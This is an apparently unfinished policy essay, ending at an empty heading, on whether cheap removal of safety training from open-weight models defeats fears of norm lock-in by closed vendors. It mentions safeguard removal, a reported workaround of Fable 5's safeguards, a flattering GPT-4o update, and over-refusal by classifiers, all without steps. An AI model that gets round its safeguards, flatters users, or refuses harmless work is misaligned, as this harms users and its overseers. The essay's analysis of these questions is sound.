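# Does the ease of removing safety training from open-weight models answer fears of lock-in when most people use closed ones?

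## Open-weight models, closed models and the fear of lock-in

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The companies that make them also decide which requests they refuse, when they hedge and what they recommend. A handful of companies therefore set the norms, or standards of acceptable behaviour, for models that reach a very large public. Some researchers fear lock-in, meaning that these norms will persist because they have become too hard to change, whether or not people would still choose them. One reply is that anyone can remove the norms from a model whose weights, or internal numbers, are public. To judge this reply, we need to know how companies build and distribute models, and what exactly might become locked in.

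### Weights and safety training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. Programmers don't set them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, describes how developers produce them in two main stages. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text and other material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of treating a user. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, using less computing power. This includes giving the model good answers to imitate and asking people to rate its answers, so that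 further training can reward the kind they prefer.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model its developer's norms, including when to refuse. Company policy sets the targets for this training, and is shaped by law, politics and the company's own values. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) define a refusal as a response that declines a request to maintain safety and ethical standards. When they gave several systems Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. These rates don't capture everything the norms cover, since a model that lectures the user but still answers is not counted as refusing.

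Safety training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skill, so the avoidance of a subject is stored in the same numbers as the facts about it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes the belief that safety training is a filter added to a neutral core. Actual filters are separate programs that screen a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the norms trained into them, but not the filters, which stay on the server where the operator installed them.

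### Who holds the weights

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The vendor (the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves) or one of its partners runs the app or API. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further for their own purposes, but this happens on the vendor's machines and the customer never receives the weights.

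Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) complain in *Untangling AI Openness* that "open" and "closed" are crude words. An AI product has many parts, and a company can publish some and keep others private. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions that a vendor places before each user's message. Outsiders can therefore read some of Anthropic's norms but cannot change them. The weights matter most for lock-in because safety training changes them.

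A vendor that keeps its model's weights to itself can also revise the model's norms for all users at once, while the holder of an open-weight copy can revise only that copy. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that ChatGPT's behaviour shifts with regular updates, some of them unannounced, and that vendors permanently retire old versions. In one case they cite, researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if a number is prime, and scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A downloaded copy stays the same until its holder alters it. The developer cannot recall it and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot ensure that anyone installs a correction.

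Many people who use open-weight models never download them. Large models need expensive hardware, but companies offer hosted models, which are open-weight models that run on the company's server, for a fee or for free. The user gets the norms in the weights plus whatever the host has added. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that the norms in the weights can be substantial. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided questions about Chinese politics even when the researchers ran it privately. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Chinese models through a cloud service, found signs that a host had added restrictions. Sensitive questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages, which suggests that a filter on the server stopped them before they reached the model. People using a hosted model cannot alter the weights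 on the host's machine, but unlike users of a closed model, they can take the same model to another host or download it.

### Where the fear comes from

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned of "value lock-in". They wrote that a model trained on the text of one period risks enshrining that period's values, with no capacity to update as society develops. As an example of a narrow norm, they described a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. They also worried that a widely used model could slow social change. English speakers once called any unnamed doctor or lawyer "he", and activists turned "queer" from a slur into a name they use for themselves. A technology that kept repeating the older usage would have made both changes harder. They described a loop in which models influence how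 people write, and later models are then trained on that writing.

These were predictions, argued from examples. The passage's only measurement is that models are less accurate on text written after their training data ends. The group proposed continually updating models with broader and newer data. Vendors now update their models constantly, which changes the concern a little. An old downloaded copy is still frozen at one moment, but with a closed service the question is who decides what the next update contains.

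In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to show how the loop would work. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Their formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a new measurement, with some random error, and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate. The adviser then combines everyone's estimates. λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the adviser's.

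The trouble is double counting. Each person treats the adviser as an independent source, although the adviser's estimate already contains that person's own earlier opinion. She hears an echo of herself, grows more confident, and passes the extra confidence back. One full trip from the people to the adviser and back multiplies this inherited confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

When the product is below 1, the echo fades, new measurements outweigh it, and everyone reaches the truth. At exactly 1, they still reach it but are overconfident along the way. When the product is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. The random errors of the first few rounds then outweigh all later evidence, and the probability of ever reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people and one adviser, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above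 1.

That result is a theorem, so the doubts are about how well its model fits the world. The people in the model never talk to one another or check facts in a way that would break the loop. Qiu and colleagues concede that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do sources of AI ability that do not depend on human opinion. They add that a very large N does not settle whether lock-in occurs, because people give less weight to each voice as a crowd grows. The theorem is also harder to apply to norms, because it is about a quantity with a true value, and many disputes over acceptable behaviour have no agreed equivalent. But early opinions about norms, right or wrong, can still come to outweigh all later experience, as they do in the model.

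Next the team replaced the equations with conversation. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions drawn from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue them out of a view. The same model also played an authority that summed up everyone's opinions and announced the result. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, opinions began in two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was at about 0.9. This shows the loop can operate in ordinary language. It is weak evidence about people, because one small model played every part, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new facts that might disturb the consensus.

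The third part of the study analysed real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from a site that relayed messages to ChatGPT. The data covered 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The team extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the team's main measure, the trend bent downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A stricter test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were. The effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly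 missed significance.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Falling diversity is also much weaker than lock-in, as people who raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot may hold the same range of views as before.

Nothing in the study represents safety training. The loop entrenches whatever users already tend to believe, whereas the fear about closed models is that everyone will end up with the norms a vendor chose. Other research partly connects safety training to the loop. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies of how models produce a narrower range of text than they learned from, and reports that researchers have most consistently traced the narrowing to post-training, the stage that includes safety training. It also cites evidence that narrowed output makes users' own work more alike, and suggests that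 a feedback loop may be forming. So a vendor's post-training plausibly feeds the loop, though none of the studies discussed here has measured how strongly.

### A copy, a service, a society

In these sources, "lock-in" refers to at least three different concerns. The first is whether someone who holds a copy of a model can change the norms in its weights. The second is about the services that most people use. A service can lock in norms even if every user would prefer something else, because only the vendor can change them and leaving is a nuisance. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a game theory study, uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for a collective state of this kind, in which the difficulty of leaving keeps users in a self-reinforcing arrangement even as they benefit less and less from it. The third is about the beliefs of a society, which Qiu and colleagues tried to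 model.

A case from medicine shows how much these can differ. Dai and colleagues found that in early September 2025 GPT-5 began refusing to repeat text about medication abortion. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends abortion pills by mail. The researchers note the timing but do not claim to have found the cause. If such a refusal became permanent and a popular open-weight model had it too, a nurse could download that model and train the refusal away. Her copy would then explain how the drugs work, what the risks are and what the law allows, so the refusal would not be locked in for her copy.

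Her patients still get a refusal when they ask the app on their phones, because changing the model on her own computer did not change the vendor's service. Some of them may conclude that the subject is shameful or that decent sources do not discuss it. People who draft leaflets and articles with the same app may start to leave it out. Her altered model does not help with this unless other people use it, though she could also persuade them herself. Public attitudes can also differ from the app's behavior. The vendor might drop the refusal and leave behind a habit of silence that lasts for years. Or the refusal might stay in place and have little effect on public opinion, because people also have doctors, libraries and friends.

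### The objection

Many people value open-weight models as a check on the power of vendors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts decentralising power among their benefits, and warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept the weights closed. Users make a similar point in blunter terms. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that members' reasons for doing so include getting around "prescriptive censorship". Set out in steps, the objection to the fear of lock-in runs as follows:

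1. Safety training is cheap to remove from any model whose weights are public.
2. Whoever dislikes a model's norms can therefore escape them.
3. So the norms are not locked in.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the considerable research supporting the first premise. The second premise is the disputed one. "Whoever" has to include the majority who use closed services as well as the hobbyists of r/LocalLLaMA, some of whom told one another that the tools are hard to learn and that closed models work better. "Escape" may mean getting free of the norms in one's own copy of a model, in the services other people use, or in what a society comes to believe.

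## The case that removable safety training prevents lock-in

People who accept the objection tend to begin with the question of who decides what a model may say. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of a closed model has "unilateral control" over this, so everyone who builds on the model has to accept the developer's view of acceptable behaviour. They think the decision is too important for one developer to make alone, because people increasingly get information through models, much as they do through social media platforms. People who build on an open-weight model can change its norms, so a clinic and a crime novelist can set different rules about which injuries are too gruesome to describe.

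Kapoor and colleagues also worry about monoculture, where many products depend on one model and share its faults. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because they relied on Intel and ARM chip designs. If people customise their copies of a model, the copies' behaviour may vary more, and one developer's mistake or prejudice will spread less far. This argument is inferred from what public weights make possible, not from measurements of how much customised copies differ in practice. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that a lack of expertise or affordable computing power can prevent people from taking part.

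The argument depends on safety training being easy to remove. Removing it from an open-weight model takes little money or skill, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such safeguards as "quickly and cheaply removed".

### Putting other norms in their place

Some who hold this view care more about replacing a model's norms than removing them. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that a vendor who treats Western ethics as universally correct repeats the colonial habit of overwriting the values of the people it governs. Varshney borrows from Hindu philosophy the idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, a right and wrong particular to a context, and wants communities to be able to build theirs into a model. They can do this by retraining an open-weight model, whereas they have to accept the values a provider puts into a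 closed one. In East Africa, Jacaranda Health trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili and taught it to answer questions about healthcare and farming, as a step towards a service for mothers. This shows that a local organisation can reshape a large company's model, but Jacaranda mostly added language and local knowledge, so a closer test would be overturning a norm that Meta wanted to keep.

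The engineer Oriane Peter makes a more political version of the case in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (2025). Peter compares today's vendors with the licensed printers of early modern England, where a London guild held a near-monopoly on publishing for almost two centuries. A model trained on most of the internet could in principle voice many opinions. Companies choose which ones the public will hear through alignment, which here means teaching a model which responses are acceptable. Others can use the same method on an open-weight model, and it costs far less than training one from scratch. Soon after DeepSeek released its model with Chinese censorship trained in, the American company Perplexity retrained it to remove the censorship. Peter suggests that governments could align models to give reliable voting information, or that a coalition of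 doctors could do the same for vaccines.

This proposal is stronger than it may look, because voters and patients don't have to alter anything. An organisation does the work once and offers the result to everybody. Peter acknowledges that the original training data still shapes much of what the model produces, that companies may find ways to make re-alignment harder, and that serving a large public takes expensive infrastructure. The last obstacle seems the most serious for lock-in. The doctors could probably afford to retrain a model, but they would then have to run it for millions of people and persuade them to use it instead of ChatGPT.

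In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. Any other AI is on loan from a company and subject to that company's rules, which he finds increasingly like those of a nanny state. If AI becomes central to economic life, he thinks this could be the difference between "free yeomen" (small farmers who worked their own land) and "corporate serfs". Ownership matters here for a reason beyond customisation. A company may give its users as much freedom as they would have with an open model, but it can later change the terms.

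Alexander also notes that this ownership is limited. People who hold the weights can use the model, but they can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could, so they still depend on someone else for the next one. He calls himself neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last.

Much of the business world now supports open weights too, for reasons that only partly overlap with these. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, says that customers want to avoid being "locked into a single provider". The signatories mean commercial lock-in, where a firm cannot take its data and accumulated know-how elsewhere. A firm that is free to switch vendors could still find much the same norms at the next one. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, hopes that a plurality of models will guard against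 "a single mode of thinking", but observes that the chipmaker Nvidia, one of the signatories, gains financially when many small customers train and run models. That is a reason to discount the companies' enthusiasm, but not to reject the argument. Researchers who are chiefly worried about misuse also grant the central point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists fewer single points of failure among the advantages of open-weight models.

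### Why permanence matters

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and Kapoor and colleagues add that people who have copies can share them even if the developer objects.

Safety researchers usually describe a developer's inability to withdraw an open-weight model as a danger. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. For someone worried about lock-in, the same comparison counts in favour of open weights, because a company that can withdraw a bad update to a closed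 model can also withdraw a good one.

A vendor can promise not to use that power, for example by undertaking to keep an old version running or to let adults switch off certain refusals. But whether the promise holds depends on the vendor's future management and finances, and on governments. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government order to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order obliged the company to disable both models for every customer. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored the models after the government lifted the controls.

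The order was about national security, not the models' norms, but it shows that an outside party can cut off people who have done nothing wrong from a closed model, even against the vendor's wishes. Nobody could have cut them off from a model running on their own machines. In this sense, being able to switch to such a model is a better safeguard than a promise, because users don't have to trust anyone's intentions.

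The safeguard is weaker for people who use open-weight models through a hosting company, since a government can send an order to a host as easily as to Anthropic. It also favours people who download a model early. The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads slows a model's spread even though it can't undo it, so anyone without a copy would have to get one from someone who has it. And if developers stopped publishing weights, people could still use the existing open-weight models, but those would become outdated.

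### Who takes the exit

The complaint about "prescriptive censorship" comes from Lee and colleagues' study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, which gives the most detailed picture of people who have left closed services, at least for some tasks. The team gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, kept 23 of these, and focused on the threads with the most comments. They report analysing 134 posts and 2,270 comments, although elsewhere in the study they give the sample as 124 posts and 14,813 comments. One researcher did all the coding. The method works well for identifying the kinds of reasons people give but poorly for estimating how common each one is.

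Control was a recurring reason. One member complained that unannounced updates to a vendor's API had broken their workflow, and another that repeating a request to the same API produced very different answers. Privacy was also a reason, especially for a member who used language models in therapy and couldn't send patients' words to an outside company. Some liked being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API.

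Members also objected to the norms themselves. They called vendors' safety filters "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They wanted to set their own standards of safety, and used altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. They saw the ease of undoing safety training as a benefit, though researchers often list it as a risk of open release.

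They also complained that installing the software meant picking through scattered projects with complicated instructions, and one member who had tried it called the result "a usability nightmare". Closed models were generally more capable and handled more languages well. Running models at home wasn't always cheap either. One member calculated that an Apple machine would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. Some of these complaints will be out of date, because both the software and the models have improved since January 2025.

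Using an open-weight model isn't the same as escaping its norms. The therapist who wants privacy may be content to leave the safety training in place, so the number of people running open-weight models overstates the number who have rejected a developer's norms. Members of this forum were also unusually keen, and many still found the exit hard work. People who had tried once and given up, or who had never heard of open weights, were unlikely to be writing there.

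However, Lee and colleagues found that members constantly built on one another's work. When one member released a customised model but lacked the resources to train bigger versions, others donated computing power, trained them and shared the results. Others wrote programs that made local models easier to use, including an app that runs them on a phone. So each person who leaves closed models can make it easier for others to follow.

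### Three meanings of "can escape"

The claim that whoever dislikes a model's norms can escape them could mean that someone can, that anyone can with reasonable effort, or that most people do. Easy removal of safety training establishes only the first, but the conclusion that norms are not locked in seems to require the second or third.

No norm is fixed in an open-weight copy if someone can remove it. One competent person is enough to show this, and many have. This answers the most literal fear of lock-in, that a norm trained into a model can never be removed.

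Lock-in at the level of services depends partly on whether people can leave a closed service without too much trouble or expense. If everyone could leave easily, those who stayed would be there by choice, and it would be odd to call them locked in. The evidence from r/LocalLLaMA is discouraging if each person has to install and run a model alone, but much less so if a volunteer or company has already altered the model and a host offers it through a website. The user then mainly gives up quality, and how much that matters depends on the task. A novelist who wants a convincing stabbing scene may not mind a somewhat weaker model, but someone trying to make sense of a scan result probably will.

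Users also have to notice a model's restrictions before they can escape them. A refusal is obvious, but if a model answers politely and leaves out one side of a dispute, a user may never think of looking elsewhere.

Lock-in of a society's beliefs is the hardest kind to defeat, because it depends on what large numbers of people do. Even committed supporters of open weights recognize this. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a speech to a United Nations event that the public needs a diversity of AI assistants for the same reason it needs a diverse press, but conceded that "people will just use the best system that's around" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). LeCun's answer is to make the best system an open one. Project Tapestry, which LeCun helped to start, invites countries and institutions to train a shared model together while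 keeping their data to themselves. According to Maddyness, LeCun told a Paris technology fair that anyone could then build on the model to make an assistant that suits their own values and political views. LeCun expects open models to succeed as free software did on internet servers, where it ran on ordinary machines and replaced expensive proprietary systems in the early 2000s. The project is a plan for getting most people to leave closed models, but it held its first workshop only in May 2026 and does not yet show that they will.

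Most users may not need to leave closed models, though. The feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled entrenches early opinions only if the number of people multiplied by two trust weights is above 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and it falls below 1 once 18 people stop using the adviser. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and 76 people have to leave. A minority can therefore break the loop by leaving, but only if trust in the adviser is low. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the adviser does not give more weight to the people who stay, which it might do with fewer opinions to draw on. And if everyone who left moved to the same altered model, that model could become the centre of a new loop.

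### Keeping the alternative alive

The best reply from those who hold this view is that a norm can be easy to change even if no one has changed it yet, so counting today's users doesn't show whether norms are locked in. If a few people in a town keep copies of a banned book, the whole town can still read it later. Similarly, a few thousand enthusiasts may be enough to keep other norms available, even if everyone else is happy with ChatGPT for now.

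The cost of training gives the reply some force. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train the Llama 2 models, which are now long out of date, would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices. Public weights let a group that wants different norms start from a finished, capable model and change the part it objects to, instead of first having to find that much money or a good deal more. Old copies could also serve as evidence. If assistants gradually stopped discussing some subject and vendors had retired the older versions, a preserved model could show that assistants once discussed it and that someone chose to change this.

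How far this argument succeeds depends on the definition of lock-in. If a norm is locked in only when changing it has become very hard, preserving an alternative does answer the fear, at least while the copies remain good enough to be worth using. But Qiu and colleagues also speak of lock-in when alternatives dwindle, which would include an alternative that survives only among a few thousand enthusiasts. A model is also harder to keep in use than a book, because it needs hardware, people who know how to run it, and regular work to keep it useful as the world changes.

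The reply also depends on people wanting the alternative at some point. The enthusiasts can encourage this by arguing for the alternative and showing others what it does. If they fail, a norm could last for decades despite being reversible in this sense, because nobody with a large audience wants to change it.

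## The case that closed models stay out of reach

A nurse who trains a refusal out of her own copy of an open-weight model does not change the app on her patients' phones. People who still fear lock-in rely mainly on this point. They accept that safety training is easy to remove from open-weight models, but the norms they fear are in the closed services most people use.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader version of the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). An AI system depends on data, labour, software frameworks and computing power as well as a model, and a company that releases the model usually still controls much of the rest. They grant that outsiders can examine, reuse and build on an open model. But someone who fine-tunes one starts from decisions its developer made, and may need a large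 company's computers to offer the result to the public. They conclude that openness alone does not make power in AI less concentrated.

Their subject is market power, which doesn't necessarily determine whether vendors share the same norms. Two giant vendors could disagree about what adults may read, and a hundred small ones could copy each other's rules. The argument better explains why the coalition of doctors Peter imagined would struggle to reach a large public.

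### What a vendor controls

Vendors set norms in several places, the most basic being the model's weights, and give customers a different amount of freedom in each. A business can sometimes fine-tune a closed model, for instance to write in its house style, but the vendor decides which models it may train and on what data. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in 2023, it screened their training examples for conflicts with its safety standards. Customers who want to train away a refusal therefore need permission from the vendor that trained the model to refuse.

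Vendors also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranked its own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and those above the user's instructions. Outsiders can object to a rule, but the vendor decides whether to amend it. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. Facebook set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for disputed posts, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board.

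Most people can change how a closed model behaves mainly by giving it instructions. A business that uses the API writes its own system prompt, and a ChatGPT user can save custom instructions that apply to every conversation. These can change a good deal, including the model's tone, the length of its answers and the subjects it keeps to. A crime novelist who explains that she writes for adults may well get a bloodier scene. But her instructions work only as far as the model's training allows, and the vendor can add instructions that take priority over hers.

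She has much less say over the filters. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests about hacking and stop the model from answering them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets them to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

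Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. So one company applied two sets of norms to one model and decided who got which. Anthropic can also loosen a filter when it sees fit. It later rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on them.

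A usage policy is a contract about what customers may do, and it need not affect what the model will do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms under which Anthropic let American defence agencies use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, both of which its commercial policy restricted. The agencies also had their own version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software recorded a risk score for each request, but could not block anything or show the scores to Anthropic.

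Large customers outside defence can get changes too, while a patient who is refused an answer about a disease has nobody to contact. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. According to the order, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

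The vendor also decides when to retire an old version. Businesses can often tie their software to a particular version of a model to put off an update they dislike, but only until the vendor retires that version. Retirement is permanent, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, so a customer who preferred the old norms cannot get them back.

Running a model at home does not necessarily give a person control over it. Stanger describes a new chip from Nvidia and Microsoft that lets a laptop run a model with 120 billion weights. She argues that if the vendor wrote the permissions for the assistant on that laptop and can revise them, the vendor's authority over the assistant still comes before the user's.

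### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows how far a vendor will loosen its terms for a very powerful customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

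In a January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. The strategy also barred the department from using models with "ideological 'tuning'" that gets in the way of truthful answers (Defense One, 2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

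Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

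If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide what Claude does than about what it should do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated the government's position in a post that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted after an early ruling. He wrote that authority over military operations belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

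President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C.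 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

At first sight, the dispute strongly supports the view that closed models stay out of reach. A department with a large contract and the power to blacklist its supplier could not get two clauses removed, and a teacher who dislikes one of Claude's refusals has far less leverage.

But the two clauses were not trained into the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see directly how the department used Claude, and that it had no back door into a model once the military had installed it. Anthropic therefore had less control over this closed model than over its public app, and the dispute is better evidence about who writes the terms than about who can change the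 model's behaviour.

The dispute also shows that a government can hurt the business of a vendor it cannot persuade. Reuters reports Anthropic's estimate that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Ordinary users did not feel this directly, and Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Still, other vendors can see how much business they might lose by keeping a restriction that the government dislikes. The government has also used its spending to influence norms more generally. An executive order of July 2025, mentioned in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), bars federal agencies from using models with ideological biases or social agendas. A vendor could meet such a rule with a separate government version, as Anthropic did with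 Claude Gov. It might also find it cheaper to train one model to suit the government and give it to everybody, though nothing in these documents shows that a vendor has done so.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government's export-control order of 12 June affected the public service itself, leading Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Fable 5 had been out for three days. Anthropic's other models kept working. The company wrote that the order came without details of the security concern, and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

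The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The parties disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that the researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, and that several weaker models could do the same. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Who was right matters little to the question of control, because the government did not need to convince Anthropic or its customers before the model became unavailable.

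Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company concedes that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users therefore got back a slightly stricter service, and they had no part in the negotiations that preceded its return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). The order was aimed at foreign nationals, who cannot vote for the government that defines those interests.

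This case concerns hacking, where many people who dislike paternalistic chatbots would still want somebody to be able to step in. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. The worry for lock-in is that a government that can make a vendor withdraw a model over software flaws could try to do the same over what the model tells people about an election or a war. The order of 12 June shows how quickly a vendor may have to comply.

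Government involvement in model releases is also becoming routine. Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable future models and their safeguards before release. DW reported that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Stanger describes an executive order of 2 June under which companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The process for choosing those models is classified, and she writes that officials showed the detailed framework to a handful of companies in August and will not publish it. The public therefore cannot argue with these rules as it could with published ones.

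These events also count against the simplest version of the fear. Anthropic took less than three weeks to change what Fable 5 would answer, so the norms of closed models are not fixed. If lock-in means that change has become very hard, whether these norms are locked in depends on who wants to change them. Change was easy for Anthropic, possible for the Commerce Department, and close to impossible for everyone else, at least by direct means. A norm could last a very long time if the few people able to change it are content with it, but it could disappear quickly if they are not, so someone who likes the present norms has almost as much reason to worry as someone who wants them gone.

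### Moving between closed services

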